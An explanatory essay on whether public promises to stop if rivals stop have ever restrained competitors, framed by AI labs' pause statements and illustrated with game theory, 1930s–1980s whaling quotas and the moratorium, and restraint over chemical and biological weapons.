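# Have public promises to stop if rivals stop ever brought competing firms into line?

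## What a conditional promise to halt is and when it could work

A conditional promise to halt is a public statement that the speaker will stop an activity if a stated condition holds, usually that its rivals stop too. Governments have made them about nuclear tests and chemical weapons, and companies about CFCs, cigarette advertising and prices. Whether these promises have ever brought competing firms into line now matters for AI companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has written that it would expect to slow or pause if other companies near the frontier verifiably did so (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The four biggest AI companies also all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday in September (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

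Promises to halt come in several forms that are easy to confuse. Suppose a fishing company makes such a promise about trawling at night.

- A *bare conditional* lets the speaker carry on until the condition holds: "We will stop night trawling on the day our competitors stop."
- In a *matching halt* the speaker stops first and says it will resume unless rivals follow: "We stopped last night, and we start again on 1 June unless the others have stopped by then."
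- A *threshold clause* binds every signatory once a stated number or market share of parties has joined: "This ban takes effect when companies landing 80 per cent of the catch have signed it."
- An *evidence condition* commits the speaker to stop if someone establishes a fact or a legislature passes a law, whatever rivals do: "We will stop if the fisheries institute finds that night trawling harms the spawning stock."

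A fishing company that promises only to stop if its rivals stop gives up nothing when it makes the promise. If it makes a matching halt, it loses catch from the first night. Under a threshold clause, it loses nothing until enough competitors are taking the same loss. An evidence condition may require it to stop alone, though it can usually dispute the evidence first.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models that fit. In each, two firms decide whether to halt or to race on. The numbers below are invented monthly earnings, with firm A's first. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

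| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B halts, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by halting. If B races, A earns 1 by racing and nothing by halting. A does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by halting.

Change one number and the game becomes the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together. The firm that races alone now earns 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers desert it or because the activity is dangerous even to the winner:

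| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each firm now does best to halt if its rival halts, but still does best to race if its rival races. Both firms halting and both firms racing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice.

A promise can change behaviour in the assurance game because a firm's best choice there depends on what it expects its rival to do. If A thinks B will halt with probability *p*, halting earns A an average of 3*p* and racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Halting is better once *p* passes one half, so a statement that raises A's estimate from 0.3 to 0.6 would lead A to halt instead of race. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing earns 1 + 3*p*, always 1 more than halting, so A would race even if it were certain that B would halt. A promise has no effect there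 unless something else changes the payoffs.

A firm that says "we will stop if they stop" is in effect claiming to have the payoffs in the second table. Outsiders can rarely check that claim, and a firm with the payoffs in the first table would also like them to believe it.

### Two honest firms that never stop

Suppose both firms are in the assurance game, where each prefers a joint halt, and each publishes only the promise "We will stop if you stop." Both keep their word if both stop, but they also keep it if both carry on, because neither condition is met. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) make the same observation about a prisoner's dilemma in which each player commits to match the other's move. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments. Some pairs of conditional promises cannot both be kept. If two shops each advertise that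 they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

So two companies could each sincerely promise only to stop if the other stops, and both could keep racing for decades without breaking their promises. The absence of a halt in past cases is therefore weak evidence that the companies were bluffing.

Kalai and colleagues remove the circle by making each party's commitment depend on the other's published commitment, not on the action that results from it. In their example, each spouse in a divorce may hire a lawyer of a known type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse gains by switching, because the other side's lawyer would recognise the switch and turn aggressive. Hiring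 the flexible lawyer never leaves a spouse worse off than another choice would.

For a halt, the sentence becomes, "We will stop on 1 March if by 28 February you have published this same sentence." The firm can check whether the condition holds by looking at what its rival has published. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any finite two-player game, a rich enough set of such conditional commitments can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

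The theorem assumes that the lawyer carries out the commitment automatically and that the other side can see for certain which lawyer it faces, and a press release has neither feature. The theorem also allows many equilibria, including one in which both spouses have hired tough lawyers and neither has a reason to switch. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the parties to need ordinary conversation first, and then a single contract that takes effect only if both sign it. One shared text works better than two statements drafted separately.

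### A date, a first move, a threshold

The date in that sentence, 1 March, matters because a promise to stop "when you stop" leaves each firm waiting for the other, whereas a date sets a time for both to stop. If the rival has not responded by then, the speaker is no longer bound by its promise. A date does not make stopping profitable, however, and in the prisoner's dilemma neither firm would stop.

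A simpler approach is for one firm to halt first. Once A has halted, B's condition is met, so B must halt too or break its promise. In the assurance game B also wants to halt, since it earns 3 a month by halting and 2 by racing alone. While A waits, it earns nothing instead of 1 a month. If B takes three months to follow, A loses 3 in total, which it recovers within six weeks of the joint halt, because each firm then earns 2 a month more than when both race. In the prisoner's dilemma, B has a reason to delay, because it earns 4 for every month that only A has halted. Only the threat that A will resume, which would cut B's earnings to 1, gives B a reason to halt. A firm that halts first against such a rival therefore needs to set a short deadline and convince the rival that it will resume if the deadline passes.

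If promises to halt take effect only once enough firms have made them, no firm has to go first. Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, work through the case of neighbours who want a streetlight. Suppose the light costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. They hand money to a collector, who buys the light if the total is sufficient and otherwise refunds everybody, so neither loses money if the total falls short.

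Making pledges safe is not enough to get the light built. If each neighbour expects the other to give nothing, each would have to pay the full price of 1 for something worth 0.6, so giving nothing is still an equilibrium. Bagnoli and Lipman rule out this equilibrium by reasoning that no sensible neighbour gives more than 0.6, and that each knows this of the other. A gift under 0.4 can therefore never complete the sum, whereas a gift of 0.5 costs nothing if it fails and might secure the light. Once both neighbours reason this way, neither pledges zero. The general result is that the light gets built whenever its total value to the neighbours exceeds its cost.

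The streetlight result does not carry over easily to halts. Bagnoli and Lipman assume that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which competitors rarely do. Their collector holds the cash, while a firm that signs a halt keeps control of its own ships or factories after the clause takes effect. The result is also simplest when the good is all or nothing. Suppose two neighbours could have one light for 1 or two for 2.3, and each values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7. Together they would do best to buy both. But at least one neighbour must be giving 1 or more, and that neighbour can take 1 back, lose only the second light, and gain 0.3 overall. Bagnoli and Lipman need a series of collection rounds to fix this. A promise to slow down by degrees resembles the two-light case, because a firm that speeds up a little harms the common effort only a little and keeps all of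 its own gain.

Competitors that have not joined can take the business the others give up. If a promise takes effect once companies with 80 per cent of a fishery's catch have signed, a fifth of the catch may be left to outsiders. A higher threshold would shrink that share but let a smaller company block the arrangement by refusing to sign.

### Cheap talk, and talk that costs something

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs nothing to make, doesn't bind the speaker and can't be verified. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that such talk can be meaningful and give two tests for believing it. A message is self-committing if the speaker has reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. For example, "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests when the speaker wants the listener's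 company for dinner.

The promise "I will halt" fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game it passes only the first. A firm that expects its rival to believe the promise will want to keep it, but a firm that secretly plans to race also wants its rival to halt, because it then earns 2 instead of 1. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded in 1990 that an agreement in this kind of game conveys no information. Farrell and Rabin accept his reasoning but suspect that talk would still help.

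In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested the disagreement with students in Barcelona, who played for small sums with anonymous, changing partners. One player in each pair sent a written message announcing an intended move, and then both chose. In three versions of the stag hunt, pairs reached the good outcome 86 per cent of the time, compared with 13 to 21 per cent when nobody could send a message. The messages were much less reliable in a prisoner's dilemma, where 79 per cent of senders announced that they would cooperate but only about 12 per cent of those did.

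Two findings weaken the stag-hunt result. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) let both players announce their intended choices. Players announced the good option 81 per cent of the time but chose it only 42 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent without announcements. Even when both had announced it, each followed through only half the time. That rate was 96 per cent in a variant where a player choosing the safe option had no stake in what the partner did, as Aumann's argument predicts. A firm in a race nearly always has a stake in its rival's halt. Charness also found that when senders had to choose their move before writing the message, behaviour drifted back towards what it had been without messages. A firm's announcement that it has already stopped, which nobody can check, may therefore persuade less than a stated intention to stop.

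A promise to halt is more credible if breaking it would hurt the firm that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer would now lose $5,000 by paying more, and the seller can see that. Companies usually commit themselves through the right to be sued, which Schelling treats as an unusual legal privilege. Nobody would lend to or sign a contract with a firm that could not be sued, because they would have no remedy if it defaulted.

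If each firm in the prisoner's dilemma makes a conditional promise to halt, with a penalty of 2 for breaking it, the penalty applies only to a firm that races while its rival halts. The lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, which turns the first table into the second. Any penalty above 1 would make halting the best reply to a halt. Both firms racing is still an equilibrium, however, so the promise also needs a date, a first move or a threshold.

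Where no court will enforce the promise, the speaker can stake its reputation, but Schelling argues that this works only if the audience knows the original offer and can observe the final outcome. In his example from 1950, the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan, said it would increase aid to countries with sound policies and cut aid to the others. The plan lacked credibility because the agency had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A company that promises to go slower than it otherwise would have has the same problem, unless it published its plans beforehand.

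Schelling's other remedy is to divide the promise into small steps. Two donors might each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but each would be tempted to cheat once the other had paid. If they take turns sending small sums, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and each has a reason to send the next because it wants the exchange to continue. A halt that firms renew each month has the same structure, provided each firm can see whether the other halted the month before.

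### How long a breach can stay hidden

Verification is how rivals or a third party check that a promised halt is happening. How good it must be depends largely on the detection lag, the time between a secret breach and its discovery. This can be worked out from the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. While both firms halt, each earns 3 a month. A firm that secretly resumes earns 4 a month until its rival finds out *d* months later. From then on, both race and earn 1 a month.

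Let *r* be the monthly discount factor, the value today of one unit of earnings next month. At *r* = 0.9 a firm counts next month's earnings at nine tenths of this month's, either from impatience or because it sees a one-in-ten chance each month that the arrangement, or the market, will end. Honesty is worth 3 / (1 − *r*) in total. Cheating is worth 4 for *d* months and 1 for ever after, which comes to [4(1 − *r*^*d*) + *r*^*d*] / (1 − *r*). Honesty pays when

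3 ≥ 4 − 3*r*^*d*, that is, when *r*^*d* ≥ 1/3.

At *r* = 0.9, ten months gives 0.349 and eleven gives 0.314. The halt survives a ten-month lag and fails at eleven. The tolerable lag shrinks quickly as firms grow less patient or a breach grows more profitable:

| Monthly discount factor | Longest tolerable lag if a breach earns 4 | Longest tolerable lag if a breach earns 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21 months | 9 months |
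| 0.90 | 10 months | 4 months |
| 0.80 | 4 months | 2 months |

The calculation assumes that the firms return to equal positions once cheating is discovered, which may be false where progress accumulates. Breakout time is how long a firm that secretly resumes needs to gain a decisive lead. If the cheating firm gains that lead before anyone notices, it may keep earning 4 permanently, and cheating would then be the better choice at any discount factor. For the promise to work, cheating therefore has to be detected within the breakout time.

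The opening promise also does not reveal which firms mean to cheat. In Farrell and Rabin's example, one of two dominant producers tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Patient firms may have good reason to honour that bargain, but a producer planning to break it would say the same thing, because even one month of the rival's restraint is profitable. The promise would separate honest firms from cheats only if a cheat, once caught, earned so much less than it would have without the bargain that the loss outweighed its gain from cheating. With the payoffs above and a one-month lag at *r* = 0.9, earnings after discovery would have to fall below two thirds, instead of returning to 1.

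In the assurance game, a firm that secretly breaks its promise earns only 2, less than it would by keeping it, so no firm needs to be deterred from cheating. Checks still matter, because a firm will stop only if it thinks its rival has more likely than not stopped too, but fairly rough evidence can be enough.

Four questions therefore apply to any historical promise of this kind. What did the speaker promise, and on what condition? A conditional offer that nobody took up is a different event from a matching halt that failed. Did rivals change course afterwards, and how soon? Would they have done so anyway, because a law was coming, a substitute was ready or the business was already in decline? And could anyone check that they had stopped, for instance by counting ships or listening for explosions, or was there only the company's word?

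## Whaling: company quotas, national shares and the moratorium

In the 1920s manufacturers made soap and margarine from whale oil, and by the end of the decade nearly all of that oil came from the Antarctic. Fast catcher boats harpooned the whales, and factory ships processed them at sea. Norwegian and British companies owned almost all of these fleets and kept adding to them. The biologist Sidney Holt, in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, counts 17 factory ships in the 1927–28 season and 41 in 1930–31, when they made 3.6 million barrels of oil from more than 40,000 whales.

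### Company quotas in the 1930s

Buyers did not want that much oil. In the spring of 1931 the price fell from £25 a ton to £10 within a few months, according to *The International Whaling Situation* (1938). The Norwegian companies, many of them in debt for new ships, kept their whole fleet at home for the 1931–32 season. A New Zealand newspaper report of August 1932, *Antarctic Whaling*, put the idle equipment at 27 factory ships and 149 catchers.

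The Norwegians stopped because they expected to lose money, without requiring their rivals to stop too, and the British companies sailed anyway. Unilever, the British-Dutch soap and margarine group, dominated the market for whale oil and owned two whaling expeditions. It advised the Norwegians against sailing and then sent out its own ships. Chr. Salvesen of Leith, the largest British whaling company, sailed too. World output still fell by three quarters, largely because the Norwegians had produced more than 60 per cent of it.

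Salvesen, a South African company and an Argentine company reached an agreement with the Norwegians in June 1932. Their contract survives in a Falkland Islands government file, *Restriction of whaling operations in the Antarctic during the season 1932-33* (1932). Each company took a quota equal to the average of its 1930–31 production and its capacity, less 38 per cent, which limited the signatories to 1.93 million barrels in total. The companies also set each quota in blue whales, at 110 barrels per whale, so that a firm that wasted carcasses would reach its whale limit before its oil limit. Two fin whales, three humpbacks or five sei whales counted as one blue whale. A firm that exceeded its quota had to share the surplus oil among all the signatories in proportion to their quotas, so it would have borne the cost of catching the extra whales but kept only a fraction of the proceeds.

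The 1932 contract allowed transfers of these quotas only within a group of companies, although Holt describes them as freely tradable between companies. A group could still catch its whole quota with its newest ships and leave the others in harbour, which was the main attraction of pooling.

Each company also gave a written guarantee of £1 10s for every ton of its quota, which it would forfeit if it sold or rented a factory ship to an outsider that did not accept the limit. A committee of five, including a Salvesen, held the guarantees and could demand any information. The companies resembled Schelling's house buyer, who made his word credible by betting money on it.

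Antarctic output in 1932–33 was 2.46 million barrels, a third below the peak, and it stayed near that level for four seasons. The signatories produced 2.09 million barrels, which exceeded their nominal quotas but was within the allowance for firms that got more oil from each whale. Compliance was fairly easy to check because all the oil had to be brought into port to be sold. The agreement did more for the price of oil than for the whales. As blue whales grew scarce, crews killed more of the smaller species to make up the oil, and *The International Whaling Situation* records that the number of whales killed rose from 24,327 in 1932–33 to 30,991 in 1935–36.

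Unilever's whaling subsidiary signed neither agreement. Holt says Unilever broke ranks from the second, for 1933–34, but the British vice-consul's lists do not include the subsidiary in either. It made about 360,000 barrels of oil in 1932–33, some 15 per cent of the Antarctic total. Unilever later recommended another general lay-up to raise the price. Lars Christensen, one of the big Norwegian owners, then announced that he had already contracted to sell Unilever his oil for the next two seasons. The talks collapsed, and no agreement operated in 1934–35.

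The companies tried again in July 1935 and put their conditions in writing. The new contract would take effect only if the Norwegian government compelled Christensen's group and two other Norwegian companies to accept quotas. Salvesen agreed to cut its own quota from 360,000 barrels to 307,000, provided that the South African firm Irvin & Johnson undertook to keep to the official season. The companies that sailed paid £145,000 to the owners of four factory ships that stayed at home. Anyone who built a new factory ship for the following season would owe £100,000. The first condition was realistic because the Norwegian cabinet, after consulting British interests, had approved a law in June allowing it to impose limits (*Whaling Industry*, a newspaper report from Oslo, gives the terms). Output in 1935–36 stayed at 2.44 million barrels. Here conditional restraint did hold rivals to a limit, with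 a government able to impose it on the firms least willing to accept it.

In August 1936 the British companies made their offer in public, saying they would limit production to 900,000 barrels if the Norwegians limited theirs to 1,409,000, and proposing a three-month season starting on 8 December (Otago Daily Times' *The Whaling Industry* (1936)). The Norwegian government wanted a fixed quota for each expedition, with no transfers. Norwegian crews went on strike, and Unilever had to charter seven tugs to fetch its ships out of Sandefjord (Time's *Foreign News*). Five weeks after the offer, the two governments settled on a season from 8 December to 17 March and a limit of five to seven catchers per factory ship (*Whaling Agreement* (1936)). The British got the opening date they wanted, but neither side got its production limits, except for a few ships, and output rose to 2.66 million barrels.

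By then two new competitors had arrived. Germany wanted its own supply of fat, so its government blocked Unilever's earnings there and had them spent on factory ships. Germany had nine expeditions by 1937. Japan started with a second-hand Norwegian factory ship, the *Antarctic*, which had held a share of the 1932 quota. The ship first sailed for its Japanese owners in 1934, according to *Whaling Plans*, a New Zealand newspaper report. No agreement was in force that season, so there was no ban on selling ships to outsiders.

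In 1936 a Norwegian diplomat told British officials in confidence that Oslo wanted limits established before the German and Japanese fleets were operating regularly (*Boycott declared by Norwegian trade unions against British whaling companies*, another Falklands file). Britain and Norway also tried to dissuade Germany from whaling by offering to supply its oil for several years, but two Norwegian companies sold their expeditions to Germany instead. Japan stayed away from the 1937 whaling conference. The unofficial explanation was that it would not accept limits until its fleet approached the British and Norwegian fleets in size. A country has good reason to build more ships before negotiating if it expects quotas to be based on fleet capacity.

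In 1937–38 the British fleet, the Norwegian fleet and all other fleets combined each produced about a third of the world's whale oil, according to the official count in *International Whaling Statistics XIII*. Antarctic output reached 3.3 million barrels, close to the level of the 1931 glut. The price had dropped to £13 10s a ton by the time of Beck's 1938 report to Washington, *The Consul General at Oslo (Beck) to the Secretary of State*. Some Norwegian producers blamed the drop on a Japanese sale of 400,000 barrels to Unilever. Japan promised that year to observe the international rules after one more season, and in 1939 its government told companies that it "hoped" they would comply, but they did not.

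### One quota for everyone

After the war, governments took over the regulation of whaling from the companies. In 1946 they signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, which created the International Whaling Commission and set an Antarctic limit of 16,000 blue whale units. The companies had devised this unit, though the convention used slightly different ratios. At American insistence, the convention barred the Commission from giving any ship or national fleet its own share. Factory ships reported their catches each week to a bureau in Norway, which closed the season on the date it expected the total catch to reach the limit.

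A captain who held back under this system left whales for the others, so each company sent more and faster boats. The catch was about 16,000 units in both 1949–50 and 1951–52, but the number of catcher boats rose from 216 to 270, so the average catch per boat fell from 74 units to 59.

From 1955–56 the companies tried to slow the race for whales by limiting the catchers attached to each factory ship, to 12 for the large new ones. Every company joined except the Soviet enterprise, whose single fleet used twice as many. In the agreement's second season the number of catchers fell from 257 to 225 and the season lasted until 16 March instead of 4 March, though the whalers attributed the longer season partly to bad weather. The Soviet fleet benefited greatly from the others' restraint, taking about 1,600 units in 1957–58 when some expeditions took 500, but its refusal to join did not wreck the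 agreement.

Britain proposed in June 1958 that the whaling countries divide the quota among themselves, outside the Commission. The Soviet Union was to get a fifth, and Britain, Japan, Norway and the Netherlands argued over the rest. The convention allowed a member to leave on 30 June if it gave notice by 1 January, which set a deadline for agreeing on shares. Norway, the Netherlands and Japan gave notice. In effect, each was saying that it would accept a common limit only if the others agreed to give it a share that suited it.

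The threats got the four governments to negotiate, but not to agree on how to divide the quota. Talks ran intermittently from November 1958 and failed again in June 1959. Japan stayed in the Commission, but Norway resigned, the Netherlands followed, and the Commission set no overall quota for 1959–60, according to a contemporary journal note titled *International Whaling Commission*. Carrying out the threat had freed every country from the overall limit, including those it was meant to press, and the Commission left the limit suspended for the next two seasons as well.

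Norway rejoined in 1960 and the Netherlands in 1962. In June 1962 the five countries agreed on shares: 33 per cent for Japan, 32 for Norway, 20 for the Soviet Union, 9 for Britain and 6 for the Netherlands. The withdrawals may have helped by showing what a season without a limit looked like. But three years is a long time for a threat to take effect, and whales had become scarcer in the meantime. In the first season under the shares, the fleets caught only about 11,300 units against a limit of 15,000, so the agreement barely restricted them. National shares did remove the reason to race, and they could be transferred. Japan bought out the British and then the Dutch, and both left Antarctic whaling within two years.

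### Soviet catches and the observers who came late

The shares depended on accurate catch reports. The 1946 convention required two inspectors on every factory ship, but the ship's own government appointed and paid them. In May 1955 Norway proposed foreign observers who would report directly to the Commission. The other members doubted that the convention allowed this, so they drafted an amending protocol and signed it in November 1956. Seven governments, including the United States and the Netherlands, had not ratified it by the following summer. Observers did not sail until 1972.

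In November 1993 the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov told a conference of marine mammal scientists that Soviet fleets had been whaling illegally on a huge scale since 1948. The introduction to the English edition of *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (Berzin 2008), a memoir by a Soviet whale scientist, describes that speech. *A Whale of a Deception* (Clapham and Ivashchenko 2009) reconstructs one case in which a fleet swept the north-western Indian Ocean for about two weeks, and almost all of its kills were illegal.

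During the season, Holt writes, the factory ship *Slava* over-reported its catch to the bureau in Norway, so that the total seemed close to the limit and the bureau closed the season early. The *Slava*'s catchers carried on after the other fleets stopped. After the season, the Soviet enterprise under-reported its catch. The Norwegian operators had some idea of what was happening, but they had no inspectors aboard who could prove it.

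Some Soviet scientists had kept records of the real catches, so researchers could work out the true numbers and compare them with the figures the Soviet Union had sent abroad. For the Southern Hemisphere, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2012) give 185,778 whales reported and 338,336 killed, a gap of more than 150,000. Inverse gives worldwide totals of about 360,000 reported and 550,000 killed, though more detailed counts put the gap nearer 180,000.

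The observer scheme of 1972 made cheating harder but did not end it. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how catcher crews radioed ahead when they had an illegal whale, so that the factory ship's crew could distract the observer. Half an hour was enough to cut the animal up beyond recognition. Soviet crews killed at least 17 blue whales this way in the scheme's first year. That is a tiny number beside the earlier frauds, so a single foreign observer on deck probably did more to limit cheating than two decades of paper returns. The earliest of those frauds had gone undetected for as long as 45 years, and no plausible penalty could have deterred a fleet that expected to get away with it for that long.

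### The objection rule and the moratorium

Article V of the 1946 convention contains a rule that turns each country's consent into a conditional promise. It works in four steps.

1. The Commission adopts a change, such as a lower quota, by a three-quarters majority and notifies every member.
2. If no government objects within 90 days, the change binds them all.
3. If one government objects, the change binds nobody for another 90 days, and any other government may object in that time. A late objection gives the rest 30 more days from its receipt.
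4. The change then binds every government that has not objected. An objector stays free until it withdraws its objection.

The rule protects a country from the outcome it most fears, stopping whaling while a rival continues. A government can vote for a limit, see who refuses it, and then refuse as well. But one refusal can undo the whole decision. In 1955 the Commission voted to cut the Antarctic limit to 14,500 units from the 1956–57 season. The Netherlands objected, and Britain, Panama, South Africa, Norway, Japan, the United States and Canada followed. The Soviet delegation declined to join them and called the cut "a correct and progressive step", while its whalers were falsifying their returns. The cut went through a year later, when the Commission passed it again for a single season and the Dutch, though still opposed, did not object.

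In July 1982 the Commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, but this time no other members followed them. Most members had no whaling industry by then and lost nothing by accepting the limits. Iceland still had a whaling industry, but its parliament decided by a single vote not to object. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983.

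Japan gave way to pressure from the United States, which had no commercial whaling fleet. Under a 1979 American law, a country that undermined the Commission's work would lose at least half its fishing allocation in American waters, and Japanese boats took large catches off Alaska. In November 1984 the two governments agreed that Japan would withdraw its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988, and that Washington would not apply the penalty. Conservation groups sued to force the penalty, and the Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four in 1986. Japan then withdrew its objection. It soon lost the fishing rights anyway, because American boats had taken over the whole catch by 1988. Japan meanwhile began killing whales under the convention's exemption for scientific research, which lets a government issue its own permits.

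It is less clear whether the moratorium itself stopped many whalers. Schneider and Pearce argue in *Did regulation save the whales?* (2005) that economics did more than the ban to save the whales. Britain had left Antarctic whaling in 1963, the Netherlands in 1964 and Norway by the 1970s, all long before the 1982 vote. The moratorium's clearest effect was on the few countries still whaling then, and Japan's case suggests that even in those countries it needed a penalty from outside the industry to work.

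Norway never withdrew its objection to the moratorium, so the moratorium does not bind it. It paused commercial whaling after 1987 and lawfully resumed in 1993. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium, though several members disputed the reservation. Japan left in 2019 and now whales commercially in its own waters.

Iceland may be the next to stop. Its whalers went out again in June 2026 and had killed 80 of a permitted 150 fin whales by September, according to an animal welfare group's figures cited in *Iceland towards ban on whaling* (Williams, 2026). *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban the hunt. Licences that an interim government issued in December 2024 run until 2029.

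## Chemical weapons: from promises of no first use to inspected destruction

Poison gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. In June 1925 governments meeting in Geneva signed a one-page protocol against using chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but they left every country free to make and store them. Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the signatories agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". A government could therefore still use gas against a country that had not joined, or against a colony or rebel force that could not. If one side in a war broke the ban, the other could respond with gas.

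Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they ratified. They would be bound only towards other parties, and no longer towards any enemy that used gas or whose allies did. In effect, each party promised not to use gas as long as its enemies didn't. NTI, an American disarmament organisation, describes the result as a no-first-use agreement.

The Geneva Protocol has no verification, but a promise not to use gas hardly needs any, because the victims discover a breach almost at once. The promise does depend on the enemy being able to retaliate. Italy, a party to the protocol, used mustard gas in 1935–36 against Ethiopia, which was also a party but had no gas. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China from 1937.

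### Germany's restraint in the Second World War

Leaders repeated the conditional promise in public throughout the Second World War. On the day he invaded Poland, Hitler told the Reichstag that "whoever fights with poison gas will be fought with poison gas". In May 1942 Churchill warned that Britain would gas military targets in Germany if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. German radio responded 24 hours later by repeating that Germany would not use gas first, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Gas Warfare* (1943).

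President Roosevelt made the fullest statement on 8 June 1943, saying that the United States would never use chemical weapons "unless the first use of them is by our enemies". He warned that if any Axis power used gas against any of the Allies, the United States would retaliate against munition centres, seaports and other military targets throughout that country. Berlin radio denied that the Axis was planning to use gas and accused Roosevelt of preparing an alibi (Evening Post, *German Repudiation*, 1943).

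Germany never used gas in battle against the Allies, though it murdered millions of people with it in its extermination camps. Historians have offered three main explanations for its restraint on the battlefield. *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, compares them most fully.

The explanation that Germany held back from using gas for fear of retaliation fits 1944 best. General Ochsner, who had commanded Germany's chemical troops, thought gas could have closed whole stretches of the Normandy coast to the Allied landings. But the Allies controlled the air and planned to answer a gas attack with two raids within 48 hours, each by 400 bombers carrying only gas. German civilians had little protection. The army depended on horses to pull its supplies and did not have enough rubber to make gas masks for the horses.

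Poor preparation explains more of Germany's restraint in the early years of the war. In 1939 the German army had too little gas and protective equipment to start a chemical war, and gas would have contaminated ground that its fast tank columns had to cross. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that many of the newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began. Quick victories with ordinary weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials later gave Germany more reasons to neglect gas.

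The third explanation concerns tabun, a nerve agent that only Germany possessed. In May 1943 Hitler discussed gas with Otto Ambros, a chemist and director at the chemical company IG Farben. Ambros later described the meeting to the Nuremberg Military Tribunal. He had reported that stocks of most gases were below half of what the general staff wanted. When Hitler said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun, Ambros replied that he had good reason to think other countries knew of it too. He said they could soon copy it and make far more.

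In fact, the Allies knew nothing about tabun. The chemist Frank Dinan, interviewed in HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*, thinks Ambros deliberately misled Hitler. Ambros claimed that tabun appeared in publications as early as 1902, but Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of it. The company's patent was secret, as Ambros must have known.

Ambros told this story while on trial, when it helped him look like the man who had prevented gas warfare, and the judges gave him some credit for it. But even if Hitler had known the truth about tabun, he would still have faced the threat of Allied mustard gas, which Germany could not match in quantity. A false belief about nerve agents can at most have added to the fear of retaliation.

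SIPRI concludes that the fear of retaliation was strong but seldom needed to hold armies back, because generals on both sides disliked gas and rarely had a strong wish to use it. That seems right for most of the war. The fear probably mattered most in Normandy, where Germany had both a motive to use gas and the weapons to do so.

Roosevelt's words alone seem to have done little to restrain Japan. In June 1942 he promised retaliation "in full measure" if Japan kept using gas in China. Japan kept using it, and the United States did not retaliate, even after two American officers examined gas casualties near Hengyang in 1944. Some Japanese officers concluded that the Americans would never use gas. Japan withdrew its chemical stores from the Pacific islands only after American bombers came within range of its cities.

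Roosevelt's 1943 promise may have done more to restrain his own country. In the summer of 1945 American commanders considered using gas in the invasion of Japan. They would have needed 1,139,000 chemical bombs for the first month but had only 248,000 in the Pacific. The chiefs of staff never asked President Truman to approve the use of gas. SIPRI lists the promise among the reasons, along with the bomb shortage, fear for civilians in China and the first atomic test that July.

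### Nixon's halt and the long American pause

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon reaffirmed that the United States would not use chemical weapons first. He also gave up all use of biological weapons, limited research on them to defence and ordered plans for disposing of the stocks, whatever other countries did.

In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon said he hoped other nations would also support a British draft treaty banning biological warfare, which until then only Canada had backed. His written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, added that American intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes.

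The Soviet Union appeared to follow when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but the treaty took effect in 1975 without inspections. By then the Soviet government was secretly building Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that developed germ weapons under the cover of civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, well over a decade after it began. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

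Nixon's halt was real, but Soviet officials did not believe it. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and later defected, wrote that his colleagues took the announcement for a cover story. The internal order behind it, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, published by the Office of the Historian, still allowed any offensive research needed to work out defences. Soviet officials could not easily have checked the halt, because from outside a laboratory doing that research looks much like one developing weapons.

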